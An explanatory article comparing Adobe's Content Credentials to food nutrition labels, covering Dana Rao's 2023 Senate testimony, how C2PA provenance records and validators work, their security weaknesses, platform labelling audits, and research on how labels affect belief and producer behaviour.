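# Adobe's comparison of Content Credentials to a food nutrition label

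## What did Dana Rao tell the Senate, and what did he ask for?

Content Credentials are signed records that can accompany an image, video, audio file or document and show where it came from and how people have edited it. Adobe, which makes Photoshop, developed the technology and promotes it as a nutrition label for digital media. Dana Rao, Adobe's general counsel and chief trust officer, made that comparison on 12 July 2023 in testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Intellectual Property. He also asked Congress for new laws, including one that would stop online platforms from removing the records.

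The hearing that afternoon was about copyright. The chair, Senator Chris Coons, opened by playing "AI, AI", a song with lyrics by ChatGPT, set to the tune of "New York, New York" and sung in an imitation of Frank Sinatra's voice. The Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* (2024), lists Rao among five witnesses. Ben Brooks represented Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, and Jeffrey Harleston represented Universal Music Group. Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, explained his view of fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Karla Ortiz, an illustrator who worked on several Marvel films, spoke as an artist whose pictures AI companies had used without asking her. Most of the debate was about who should get permission, payment and credit when AI systems learn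 from human work, and Rao related much of what he said about Content Credentials to those concerns.

### The record and the comparison

The provenance of a piece of media is its recorded origin and editing history. Accurate provenance doesn't make a picture truthful, because a photographer can stage a misleading scene and still attach an accurate record of when and how she took the picture. Metadata is information that a file holds about itself, such as the date or the camera model. A Content Credential is provenance metadata with a digital signature, which lets software detect later tampering.

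Adobe founded the Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI) in 2019 as a membership group to promote provenance records and tools for them. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) writes the technical standard for Content Credentials and lets anyone use it free of charge. In *Just the facts*, an earlier article for Adobe's website, Rao named Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic as Adobe's co-founders in that coalition. The C2PA (2022) released version 1.0 of its specification in January 2022, about a year and a half before the hearing.

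Near the end of the document Adobe filed for the hearing, *Written Testimony of Dana Rao*, Rao (2023) wrote that the CAI uses Content Credentials "to function like a nutrition label for content". The record could show a name, a date, a time and the edits, and the label "travels with the content wherever it goes". Rao feared that without it people might believe lies, and might also stop believing things that are true, which he described as a serious threat to democracy. He returned to the second danger under questioning, saying that newspapers need a way to prove that the events in their pictures happened, or readers will give up on them.

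In the same sentence, Rao called the label "a stamp of authenticity". Such a stamp certifies that a product is genuine, whereas a nutrition label lists what is in the product and lets buyers judge it for themselves. The nutrition label is closer to Rao's position in the earlier article, where he argued that neither technology companies nor governments should be arbiters of truth.

Rao did not use the nutrition label comparison aloud. In his oral statement, he mentioned Content Credentials once, as a technology that could help artists keep their work out of training data and secure copyright in what they make with AI. He told the senators only later, when answering questions, that the same records could also help against deepfakes.

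### Four jobs for one technology

In written testimony, Rao described four uses for Content Credentials. The one that resembles consumer labelling is exposing deepfakes, which are realistic fabricated images, video or audio of real people or events. A viewer who knows little about how a piece of content was made can check a short factual record before judging it.

The "Do Not Train" tag works differently because it is meant to be read by software. An artist adds the tag to a picture's metadata, and web crawlers, the programs that gather material for AI training, are supposed to detect it and leave the picture out. This works only if AI companies choose to respect the request. Ortiz told the senators that opt-outs of any kind wrongly put the burden on artists, because many do not know that a dataset contains their work, and their work cannot simply be removed from a trained model. In August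 2026, Adobe's *Content Credentials overview* listed only Firefly, Adobe's own image generator, and Spawning, a CAI member, as supporting the preference.

Credit for artists is closer to a signature on a canvas than to a nutrition label. A creator cryptographically ties her identity to her work so that her name can stay with the picture when others reuse it. Rao presented this as a benefit to the artist, though viewers may also learn something from it.

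The remaining job is to prove to a copyright office or a court which parts of a work a human made. Rao gave the example of a prompt for a cat driving a 1950s sports car through the desert. The user supplies the idea, but the AI decides whether the cat is a Siamese or a tabby and how many cactuses stand behind it, so the raw output may not qualify for copyright. The artist might then repaint the car, add mountains and put a second cat in the passenger seat. Rao thought the law should protect those additions, but the artist would have to show which they were, and a record of each editing step could serve as evidence.

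Food labels do not give instructions to machines or establish who owns a recipe, so the comparison described perhaps a quarter of what Adobe wanted the technology to do. It left out the part most relevant to a hearing on copyright.

### What Rao asked Congress to do

Most broadly, Rao asked Congress to write provenance requirements into AI legislation, covering everyone who makes, uses or distributes content. He did not specify what these requirements would contain or who would enforce them.

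Rao was more specific about platforms, writing that Congress should require any platform that receives an artist's attribution to maintain it. This request is hard to reconcile with the claim that the label goes wherever the content goes, because platforms wouldn't need a law to make them keep the record if it reliably stayed with the content. Elsewhere in the testimony, Rao worded the claim more carefully, saying that an artist's identity travels across the platforms "that support Content Credentials".

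Coons pressed him on whether the law should require companies to honour opt-outs from training. Rao replied that Congress had an opportunity to mandate "the carrying of a tag like that", which was then voluntary. Requiring the tag to be carried is much weaker than requiring companies to obey it, and Rao spoke only of government and industry support for obeying it.

Rao broadened his request after the hearing, when Senator Thom Tillis, the subcommittee's senior Republican, sent the witnesses written questions. In *Questions from Senator Tillis for Dana Rao*, he asked that any product or platform receiving provenance metadata "preserve and display" it. The display requirement matters because a platform could otherwise comply by keeping the metadata in the file without ever showing it to viewers. Rao also widened his justification from credit for artists to transparency for consumers.

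Rao's third request, which had little to do with labels, was for a federal anti-impersonation right. It would let artists sue people who intentionally use AI to imitate their style or likeness for commercial gain. He wanted it to include statutory damages, which are amounts set by law, so that artists would not have to prove their exact losses. The right would apply even where every provenance record was complete and visible, because Rao was concerned about artists losing customers to AI-made substitutes, whether or not those customers know they are buying a substitute.

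### Two exchanges about disclosure

Senator Amy Klobuchar raised the more damaging objection to labels, though she put it to Brooks, not Rao. She had described a fake video in which Senator Elizabeth Warren appeared to say that people from one party should not be able to vote. Brooks answered that metadata and watermarks give social media platforms signals they can use when deciding what to amplify. Klobuchar replied that Congress would also have to consider banning some of this material. A label or watermark does not help the artist or candidate, she said, "if everyone thinks it is them and it is not" and the notice comes only at the end.

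Part of her objection is about timing, and a record that viewers can open before they watch would partly address it. The rest is harder to answer because a nutrition label protects the person who reads it, while a deepfake often harms the person it depicts, who gains nothing from a disclosure that viewers ignore or see too late. Brooks did not defend labels on this point, and he agreed that the law needed clear rules against improper uses of a person's likeness.

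Adobe later used the timing argument in its own favour. In November 2023 Andy Parsons, the company's senior director for the CAI, gave a statement to the AI Insight Forum on elections that Senator Chuck Schumer had convened. Parsons (2023), in *Written Statement of Andy Parsons*, argued that software for detecting deepfakes makes too many errors and comes too late, after millions of people have seen the lie. A credential is there from the start, but only if the maker attached one. Parsons was clear that the system is opt-in, so a forger will presumably not use it. He argued that the public would come to expect provenance on important content and grow sceptical of anything without it. That would require far more of viewers than a food label requires of shoppers.

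In the other exchange, Tillis cited a survey finding that nearly 80 percent of consumers want explicit disclosure of AI use, and asked whether any witness disagreed. Rao did not, and said Adobe's image generator already marked everything it made as AI-created by default. But AI features were the most popular ones in Photoshop, he said, so most images would soon be part human and part machine, and "you sort of have to start thinking about what are you disclosing". Sag added that the same problem arises when writers use a chatbot to smooth their prose. He thought the spirit of a disclosure rule was right but that drawing the line would be awkward.

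Rao's point counts against a simple "made with AI" badge, and Parsons later gave a good example. A candidate shakes hands with voters, and her staff use AI to remove a distraction from the background. The photograph still accurately shows a meeting that took place, but a badge would put it in the same class as a complete fabrication. Listing the actual changes avoids this error, but viewers then have to read a longer record and judge which changes matter. In his written answers, Rao nonetheless gave Tillis a plain "yes" on disclosure and said that Content Credentials can show whether a work is human-created, AI-edited or AI-generated.

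### Adobe's interest, and how the phrase spread

Adobe had a commercial stake in these proposals. It had launched Firefly in March 2023, built with licensed images from its own stock library so that businesses could use the output with less fear of copyright claims. On the day of the hearing, Adobe (2023) announced that Firefly would accept prompts in more than 100 languages and had generated over a billion images. In the same press release, it presented the digital "nutrition label" as a feature of Firefly. A legal requirement for provenance would have made competitors add a feature that Adobe's tools already had, and would have favoured a standard that Adobe had helped to write. But the requirement would have applied to Adobe too, and rivals can use the standard for free.

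Adobe had used the phrase before the testimony, in a May 2023 release about bringing Firefly to Bard, Google's chatbot, and again that month when it announced generative AI in Photoshop. Senators had also heard a version of the idea at a Judiciary Committee hearing on 16 May 2023, printed as the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*. Senator Richard Blumenthal asked about nutrition labels for AI models, which would tell people what went into a system and whether they could trust it. Sam Altman of OpenAI called this a great idea, and the AI researcher Gary Marcus agreed but warned about the technical difficulties.

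Blumenthal's label would cover an AI model and its training data, while Adobe's label, the Content Credential, covers a single file. When Tillis asked whether AI companies should publish records of everything their systems ingest, Rao suggested requiring them only to name any known datasets or accurately describe the types of data.

After the hearing, Adobe and C2PA regularly used the comparison in their publicity. In October 2023, C2PA's *Introducing Official Content Credentials Icon* (2023) presented a small "CR" symbol that opens a "digital nutrition label", or list of ingredients, when a viewer moves the cursor over it. Marketing Brew's *Adobe debuts nutrition label icon for AI generated imagery* (2023) quoted Parsons's hope that consumers would check for credentials as habitually as they look for nutrition labels on food. Parsons used the phrase again in the statement to Schumer's forum.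 It has since appeared on C2PA's home page, *Advancing digital content transparency and authenticity*, and in slides that Adobe (2024) prepared for state legislators. It was still on Adobe's help page in August 2026.

In Digiday's *Adobe debuts new icon as a ‘nutrition label’ for generative AI content*, Parsons said that a label "five miles long" would be transparent but wouldn't help anyone. Someone therefore has to decide what a shorter label includes. Under the C2PA's approach, the creator makes much of that choice, and anything that would reveal the creator's identity is always optional.

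## What does a Content Credential state, and who checks it, compared with a food label?

A Content Credential starts with assertions, which are single statements about a file, such as which camera took the picture or which tool edited it. Software bundles these into a manifest, which makes up one credential. C2PA (2025) lists 20 standard types of assertion and lets companies add their own, but requires only two in every manifest. One lists actions, such as "created" or "edited", and the other ties the manifest to the file.

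The manifest contains a hash, a short code that software computes from the file's contents. Changing the picture changes the code, so software can later recompute it and compare it with the copy in the manifest to check whether the picture is still the one the manifest describes.

The tool that made the manifest then adds a digital signature, using a secret key that only the signer should hold. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A certificate links the public key to a company or product, much as a website's certificate helps a web browser confirm that it has reached a bank's real site. Organisations called certificate authorities issue these certificates, and C2PA keeps a trust list of the authorities it accepts.

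A validator reads all this for the viewer. It recomputes the hash, checks the signature and traces the certificate back to an authority on the trust list. If these checks pass, the viewer knows that this signer made these statements about this file, and that nobody has since altered what the signature protects. The validator does not check whether the statements are correct. According to C2PA, Content Credentials "do not provide value judgments" about whether provenance data is true, and show only whether it is "well-formed and free from tampering, valid and trusted". "Trusted" here means only that the signer's certificate comes from an accepted authority.

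The signer is usually a product rather than a person. According to the version history in C2PA's specification, version 2.0 introduced the trust list in January 2024 to cover hardware and software. That version also removed the standard assertion about AI training and the fields that identified people. Six months after the hearing, the core standard therefore no longer defined two of the four functions Rao had described, the "Do Not Train" tag and credit for artists, though artists can still attach such information in other formats.

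C2PA also doesn't prevent someone from removing the whole manifest, and many platforms drop it when users upload a file. A watermark can help recover the manifest if someone stored a copy in an online repository. A tool hides an identifying number in the picture, and a validator uses that number to look up the copy. The validator must know which repository to search, because C2PA doesn't run a central one. Without a watermark, software can search for similar-looking pictures, but C2PA recommends that a person review those matches.

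### A cat in a sports car

Rao's example of a cat driving a 1950s sports car through the desert shows what the entries would contain. He did not name the tools, but suppose the artist generates the picture in Firefly, then uses Photoshop to recolour the car and add the mountains and the second cat. If both programs attach credentials, the finished file carries two manifests.

| Entry | What it would record | What it would leave open |
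|---|---|---|
| Firefly, creation | An AI model generated the image | Whether the scene resembles any real event |
| Firefly, input | The prompt, if the software includes it | Whether the person typing it thought of the idea |
| Photoshop, source file | The artist started from the Firefly image | What she did to it in programs that keep no record |
| Photoshop, actions | A colour change, painting and an added element | How much creative judgement each step took |
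| Photoshop, second cat | The file it came from, if she pasted it in | How that cat was made, if its file had no credential |
| Signature | Which company's product made the record | Whether the artist is who she says she is |

The entries would state that an AI model made the picture, but not whether a cat ever drove through the desert. Viewers already know that a cat didn't, but the entries would look the same if the driver were a senator, and viewers would then have to work out for themselves that the drive never happened.

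The list of edits may also be incomplete. Version 2.3 of the C2PA specification recommends, but does not require, that software declare whether it has listed every action. Someone who reuses the picture in a new work can remove some of the old assertions, but not the list of actions or the hash, and the record must show what they removed.

### What the law requires of a food label

The Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990 made nutrition labels compulsory on most packaged food in the United States. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets the details in a regulation, 21 CFR 101.9, which exempts some very small businesses and foods with almost no nutrients, such as plain coffee. The Department of Agriculture has separate rules for meat and poultry.

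On the Nutrition Facts panel, manufacturers must list calories and a fixed set of nutrients, including saturated fat, sodium, total sugars and added sugars. They must also base the serving size on how much people usually eat at one time, so a company can't make a sugary cereal look healthy by declaring a tiny serving. For many nutrients, the panel also shows what percentage of the daily value, a reference amount for one day, a serving contains. The daily value for added sugars is 50 g, so a serving with 10 g shows 20 percent.

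The regulation also limits how far a label may differ from the measured amount. To test a product, the FDA combines samples from 12 packages in the same lot and measures the mixture. If the label declares 10 g of total sugars, the food is misbranded when the measured amount is above 12 g, which is 20 percent more than declared. The FDA also allows for the normal variation of the laboratory method, so it would not act on a reading of 12.1 g if the method could not reliably distinguish that from 12 g. For nutrients that people generally want more of, the regulation sets a minimum, so a food labelled as having 10 g of naturally occurring fibre must contain at least 8 g.

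Selling misbranded food is illegal under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The FDA often begins with a warning letter, but the government can ask a court to seize the food or stop its sale. A criminal conviction can carry up to a year in prison, or up to three years for a repeat offence or one committed with intent to defraud.

The FDA checks few labels. It does not approve them before sale, and companies may calculate their figures from ingredient databases without testing the finished food. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2008 that the FDA had done only limited testing of nutrition information between 2000 and 2006, and that the agency could not say how many labels it had reviewed. That evidence is old, but companies still produce their own numbers, so shoppers mostly rely on the manufacturer's honesty and its fear of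 getting caught.

### A measured amount and a reported history

Both labels therefore depend on what the producer reports. The main difference is that a rival company, a journalist or the FDA can detect a false food label by buying the cereal and measuring its sugar, whereas nobody can measure a finished picture to find out which steps produced it.

Software that tries to detect AI-made images is the nearest equivalent to a laboratory test, but it is much less dependable. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Microsoft researchers Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) speculated that the company's own detectors might be about 95 percent accurate on images from known generators when nobody is trying to fool them. They cited research in which off-the-shelf detectors had precision below 70 percent on harder tests.

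The added sugars line on a food label does resemble a Content Credential, because it states how someone made the food. Added sugar is chemically the same as the sugar already in fruit or milk, so when a food contains both, a laboratory cannot tell how much the manufacturer added. The FDA therefore requires the manufacturer to keep written records for at least two years and show them to inspectors on request. C2PA has no inspectors with a legal right to see an artist's working files.

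The credential is better protected than the food label against tampering after the product leaves the producer. A dishonest shopkeeper could stick a false panel on a jar, and shoppers would have no quick way to notice. A validator can check every copy of a picture in moments and, if the signature and hash work as intended, detect whether someone has altered the image or swapped its manifest for another picture's. This protects the producer's statement from other people, but it doesn't stop the producer from making a false one.

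Food law also specifies what a label must cover, whereas C2PA requires only two assertions, and most of the contents depend on the tool and its user. Two pictures made in the same way can therefore carry valid records of very different lengths. Food labels list percent daily values, so a shopper can compare 20 percent with 5 percent, but Content Credentials give viewers no similar scale for edits such as "colour adjusted, element added".

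A missing Content Credential is also harder to interpret than a missing food label. A manufacturer that sells cereal without a Nutrition Facts panel has probably broken the law, but a picture may lack a Content Credential because the photographer used an older camera, a platform removed the record, or a forger never attached one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a manifest as evidence of provenance when present and "silent when absent". Young and colleagues worry that viewers will draw conclusions from its absence anyway. The scepticism that Parsons expected could also affect videos of human rights abuses filmed by witnesses who had no suitable device.

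### The April 2026 security analysis

The credential's advantage depends on validators catching tampering, but Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, found that validators often miss it. Most of the team work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one works at the National Security Agency. The team studied version 2.2 of the specification, a selection of validators and an early version of C2PA's product certification programme. They also used formal methods to analyse the system's rules mathematically.

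The researchers tested whether C2PA meets five goals. C2PA claims to meet two of them, which are that validators can detect tampering with the credential and with the protected parts of the file. The researchers added three that they consider essential: the signing device and the validator should agree on when the signing took place, validators that follow the same rules should reach the same verdict, and a change anywhere in the file should be detectable. They concluded that C2PA meets none of the five. Failing the first two means that the system does not do what C2PA says it does, while the other three failures are criticisms of the design, since C2PA never promised to meet those goals.

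The most serious problem is that C2PA does not require validators to check whether a certificate has been revoked. A certificate authority can revoke a certificate when someone steals or misuses the signing key, much as a bank cancels a stolen card. C2PA made the check optional to protect privacy, because asking an authority about a certificate can reveal what someone is looking at. Golaszewski and colleagues reply that validators could protect privacy better by downloading lists of revoked certificates, but the specification forbids that method.

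They also found that validators could give conflicting results about whether an image was valid and whether AI had made it. Dates could change without warning to the viewer, and so could information in parts of a file that the hash leaves out. On one Google phone, those parts included the location. C2PA allows parts to be left out so that people can remove private details later.

Some credentials have stopped passing validation. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. Federal law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months. Under C2PA's standard, a timestamp from a trusted service can keep a manifest valid after its certificate expires, but the signer has to add it in time.

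The revocation problem arose with Nikon's Z6 III camera, which gained Content Credentials in a software update on 27 August 2025. A photographer, Adam Horshack, found a flaw and eventually got his camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane. Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) quoted an email from Nikon telling users that it would invalidate the certificates and that their images' credentials could no longer serve as proof of provenance.

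The common validation tools did not check for revocation by default, so they kept accepting the images. When Horshack forced a check, his images failed, as they should have. He thought Nikon had done everything it could, and he asked the developers of one widely used tool to change its default.

Sources disagree about when the revocation took place. Golaszewski and colleagues date it to November 2025, but PetaPixel reported on 22 September that Horshack's images already failed a forced check. September also better fits the researchers' summary of 23 April 2026, which describes a test "over six months later". In that test, Adobe's validator still reported the signature as valid, another certified validator reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation.

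### How far the repairs go

Before the study came out, C2PA defended its choice of technology in a September 2025 paper, arguing that its type of certificate has protected websites and PDF documents for decades. Golaszewski and colleagues accept that the underlying cryptography is sound, but say the faults lie in how C2PA put the parts together. C2PA also acknowledged in its paper that it had never requested an independent review of its specifications, though others had carried some out.

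Version 2.3 fixed part of the problem. Announcing it in February, C2PA (2026) advertised "stronger security" and better detection of tampering. Software can now record which version of the rules it followed, information whose absence the researchers had named as one cause of conflicting verdicts. They say that C2PA adopted some of their suggestions in version 2.3, as Google did in its Pixel 10 Pro phone, but that version 2.4, released in April 2026, addressed none of their remaining concerns. Version 2.3 also allowed one of C2PA's hashing methods to leave out parts of a file, a practice the researchers want to end.

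C2PA also runs a conformance programme that certifies products that make or read credentials. Companies sign a legal agreement and provide evidence that they follow the specification, and C2PA publishes a list of those that pass. The programme also sets security levels for products that make credentials. A certificate authority assesses how well a product protects its signing key and other parts, and records the level in the certificate. A validator could then show whether a picture came from a well-protected device or a weaker one.

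These levels would help most with cases like Nikon's, where the weakness is in the signing device. They would help less with validators, for which Golaszewski and colleagues found no defined security requirements. The researchers also say that certification relies largely on companies' own reports, and that nobody examines the source code or tests how the product works. Food companies largely report on themselves too, but the FDA can test the food and go to court, while C2PA can remove a product from its list.

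Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA, argues for combining signed records with watermarks. Young and colleagues examined 60 possible combinations of results from a manifest, a watermark and a search for similar images. Only 20 gave high confidence that the file and its record were unchanged. In all 20, either the manifest was still attached and passed every check, or a watermark led to a stored manifest whose hash matched the file.

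If a platform shrinks or compresses a picture, the watermark may survive and lead to the right manifest, but the hash will no longer match. The viewer might find a useful record, but the validator cannot confirm that the picture is the one the signer described. Young and colleagues recommend that public tools show only high-confidence results and leave the weaker ones to forensic experts. They still expect skilled attackers, such as those working for governments, to defeat all three methods.

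They are also cautious about where the signing takes place. A company can protect its own servers well, but people can alter the programs on computers they control, including the one that writes the manifest. In Rao's example, Firefly would generate the first cat on Adobe's servers, while the artist would add the second in Photoshop on her own machine. The record of her own work, which she needs to show a copyright office, would therefore be less secure than the record of Firefly's.

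## Do these labels reach people, and do they change what people believe or what producers do?

A Nutrition Facts panel stays on the cereal box, but a Content Credential is often lost the first time a file is uploaded to a social media platform. Viewers then depend on whatever notice the platform chooses to add.

The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes a small test of whether Content Credentials reach viewers. Its journalists made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and confirmed that it carried a credential from OpenAI stating that generative AI had created it. They posted the video on eight platforms with the default settings, and all eight removed the credential. Only YouTube gave viewers any notice, the words "Altered or synthetic content", which people had to click on the video's description to find. Google, which owns YouTube, replied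 that adoption would take time. Some of the eight platforms belong to Google, Meta and Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, and all three companies sit on the steering committee of C2PA, the group that runs the Content Credentials standard.

One video is too few to estimate a failure rate, but Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, has run two larger audits. For the first, in autumn 2025, it published 516 posts containing AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or about 33 percent. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55 percent. TikTok labelled only content made with its own tool, while Google and Meta often failed to label content made with theirs. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings and described labelling as a work in progress. Parsons told Indicator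 that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes keep it for internal use.

For its second audit, in early 2026, Indicator posted more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Every platform except Instagram had improved. In September 2026, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues tested a wider range of tools in *Drowning in AI Slop*. They generated 17 files with ten AI products and uploaded them to four platforms, which labelled 36 of the 59 uploads.

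| Platform | Share labelled by Indicator's count, early 2026 | Share labelled by Rijsbosch and colleagues' count, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | 82% (14 of 17) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | No test |
| Pinterest | 67% | No test |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| X | No test | 41% (7 of 17) |
| YouTube | About half | 63% (5 of 8) |

The two audits used different files, so the columns are not strictly comparable. Instagram's improvement still looks real, because in September it labelled all five files from Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies whose tools Indicator had used. YouTube, however, labelled everything from OpenAI in March but missed an OpenAI video in September. Adobe's files carried Content Credentials that passed verification, but only four of seven uploads got a label.

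IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, attributes many of the misses in Indicator's second audit to incompatible formats. Meta's generator recorded its use of AI in IPTC's photo metadata, which Instagram read but LinkedIn didn't. Google and OpenAI put the same information in a C2PA manifest. LinkedIn could read that format, but Instagram apparently couldn't. Pinterest checked for both but could parse only OpenAI's simpler manifests. Food law avoids this problem by requiring a single format for the nutrition panel.

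Those audits used files that testers had uploaded straight from the generator, but ordinary handling can remove the record before upload. *The Indicator Guide to AI labels* (Mantzarlis, 2025) found that cropping an AI-made video, or just saving it to a laptop, was enough to strip the metadata that many platforms rely on.

Rijsbosch and colleagues also collected 10,722 recent posts, most of them found with search terms such as "war" and "flood", and examined 500 by hand. The platform had labeled only 33 percent of the posts they judged to be deepfakes, and the deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. The researchers identified fakes mainly by eye, so they will have missed any that looked real to them.

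A platform may add a label and still discard the record. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their files again, most of the original signals were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools could detect. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) says the company began adding invisible watermarks to its images because uploads, resizing and screenshots can destroy metadata. The watermark identifies the company whose tool made the picture, but doesn't record later changes. Most people who see anything at all therefore see a short badge rather than the list of edits that Rao compared to a nutrition label.

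### Labelling work that is partly AI-made

Meta soon ran into the problem Rao had raised with the senators, that many images are part human and part machine. It first labelled images "Made with AI", then hurriedly changed the wording to "AI Info" after a backlash from users who thought it had wrongly flagged their work (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025, *That's another doom I haven't thought about*). The new wording is less likely to be false but gives viewers less information.

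Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* that from December 2026 Meta requires labels on realistic AI-generated images, video and audio on Facebook and Instagram, but not on images with minimal edits. Someone still has to decide which edits count as minimal. Parsons's example of a candidate's photograph with a distraction removed from the background would probably be exempt, but it might not be if the edit removed a protester.

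A fuller disclosure avoids some of this, but its design can mislead people too. In *More Human or More AI?*, Kusters, Prajod and colleagues (2026) showed 32 people news articles that either a journalist or an AI had mostly written, with four kinds of disclosure. Plain text was the least effective at explaining how the journalist and the AI had worked together. A timeline organised by who did what made the AI's share seem larger in the mostly human articles. One organised by task made the human share seem larger in the mostly AI articles. The study was small and covered written news, but anyone designing a display for edited pictures would face the same difficulty.

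### Belief in deceptive pictures

The early experiment on provenance records had five authors, including Parsons and another Adobe employee. In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023) showed 595 people in the United States and Britain a mock Twitter feed. Each person rated nine posts on a five-point scale for how much they trusted the picture or video and how far they agreed with a claim about it. They then rated the same posts again, this time with an icon that opened a record modelled on the C2PA standard.

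The records helped most with composites, which are pictures made by combining several others. Agreement with the false claim fell by 0.92 points for lifestyle pictures and 0.82 points for pictures on national topics, and trust fell by 0.75 and 0.65 points. These are sizeable changes on a five-point scale. But everyone rated the posts twice, and the researchers had just introduced the feature, so some people may have changed their answers because they thought they were supposed to. No comparison group rated the posts twice without seeing any records.

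Höltervennhoff and colleagues ran a better-controlled experiment on the simple badge that platforms tend to use. They showed 1,354 people in the European Union and the United States 24 posts, each pairing a true or false claim with a human-made or AI-generated image. One group saw no labels, another saw "AI-Generated" on every AI image, and the last saw labels that were wrong for a third of the posts. People rejected false claims with AI images 84.9 percent of the time when the image had a label and 82.1 percent when it didn't.

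That is a gain of less than three percentage points, partly because most people already rejected the false claims, which left little room for improvement. The two studies also gave people different information. Feng and colleagues' record included the original pictures behind each composite, so viewers could see how it was made. The badge only labeled the image as AI-made, and viewers had to guess what that implied about the claim.

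### Honest pictures with broken records

Feng and colleagues also tested what happens when the record itself has a problem, and the results were much worse for the technology. About half of the participants saw a feed in which some records were incomplete, as happens when someone edits a picture in software that doesn't support C2PA, and some were invalid, which is supposed to indicate tampering. The researchers did not explain these terms beforehand, because platforms don't usually explain their labels either.

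When an accurately described picture had a complete record in these feeds, agreement with the claim rose by 0.20 points. An incomplete record reduced agreement by 0.45 points and an invalid one by 1.24 points, more than the records reduced belief in any group of deceptive composites. Trust followed a similar pattern. People treated a fault in the record as evidence against the picture. The figure for incomplete records comes from a single news article, so its exact size doesn't mean much. The penalty for an invalid record is a concern because unaltered pictures can fail validation.

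We can't draw conclusions from their experiment about honest pictures with no record, because every post in the second round had an icon. This is a serious gap, because when a platform strips the record, most viewers see the picture without one.

An accurate AI label can also reduce belief in something true. In Höltervennhoff and colleagues' experiment, people were less likely to believe true claims when the accompanying AI images had labels. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) similarly reports that a representative sample of British adults found an article less accurate when it carried an AI label, although the label had few wider effects.

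Viewers may be unable to tell when a label is wrong. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) recorded the brain activity of 30 people as they looked at real and AI-generated faces, some with false labels. The measured responses varied with the label but did not differ between real and generated faces.

### The credibility of unlabelled pictures

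Parsons hoped that people would become sceptical of content without provenance. But research suggests that putting warning labels on some items can make people trust the unlabelled ones more, perhaps because they assume someone has checked them. Psychologists call this the implied truth effect. Mitrevska and colleagues note that it persists even after researchers explain to participants how the labelling works.

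Höltervennhoff and colleagues found something similar with AI badges. When AI images were labeled, people more often believed false claims illustrated with ordinary photographs, which had no label. When the researchers labeled only some AI images, people were also more likely to believe false claims attached to the unlabeled ones than when every AI image was labeled. Altay and Gilardi's earlier study of AI labels on news headlines did not find this spillover, so it may depend on the type of content.

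Höltervennhoff and colleagues measured the overall effect with a statistic called sensitivity. They converted the shares of true and false claims that people accepted to a scale of standard deviations, then subtracted the figure for false claims from the figure for true ones. Someone who guesses scores zero. The average was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. The drop is tiny and only just statistically significant, but it means that labels made people slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones.

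Still, about 76 percent of those who saw the labels said they wanted them on real platforms. People were also suspicious of the labels, and 67 percent of the group that saw only correct labels thought they had noticed unlabeled AI images.

These results make the gaps in coverage more worrying. If platforms label a third of deepfakes, the other two thirds appear in feeds where viewers have learned to expect a label on AI content.

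### What food labels changed

Shangguan, Afshin and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors*, combined 60 studies from 11 countries, covering packages, menus and signs in shops. Labelling reduced people's intake of calories by 6.6 percent and total fat by 10.6 percent, and increased their intake of vegetables by 13.5 percent. It had no significant effect on several other things, including saturated fat, fruit and whole grains.

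More recent evidence on calorie labels points to a smaller effect. Cochrane's 2025 review, *Can calorie (energy) labelling change people's selection and consumption of food*, pooled 16 randomised studies of what people chose and found that labels led them to choose 1.8 percent fewer calories, or 11 fewer in a 600-calorie meal. The reviewers are confident in that figure but much less confident in their estimate that people ate 5.9 percent less, because most of the studies measuring how much people ate were short and took place in laboratories. After England made large food businesses display calories, *Changes in out-of-home food purchasing following the introduction of England’s calorie labelling* found no evidence that people bought fewer calories.

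Producers sometimes changed more than shoppers did. Shangguan and colleagues found that labelling reduced the artificial trans fat in products by 64.3 percent and the sodium by 8.9 percent. The trans fat figure comes from only three studies and the sodium figure from four, and the 95 percent confidence interval for trans fat runs from 37.5 to 91.1 percent. *How Much Can Product Reformulation Improve Diet Quality in Households with Children* also reports that American manufacturers widely removed or reduced trans fat after they had to start declaring it in January 2006.

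Restaurants also responded to calorie labelling. In *Changes in Calorie Content of Menu Items at Large Chain Restaurants*, Grummon, Petimar and colleagues (2021) followed 59 American chains from 2012 to 2019. The chains did not change the calories in dishes they already sold, but the new dishes they introduced after labelling began averaged 113 fewer calories, or about 25 percent less, than those introduced before.

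A label can affect producers more than shoppers. Each shopper has to notice the panel, understand it and give up something they wanted, and most won't do that every time. A manufacturer has to decide only once to reduce trans fat, and then everyone who eats the product gets less of it, including people who have never read a label. The manufacturer may decide to do so even if only a few shoppers would switch brands, or because a journalist might compare its figures with a competitor's.

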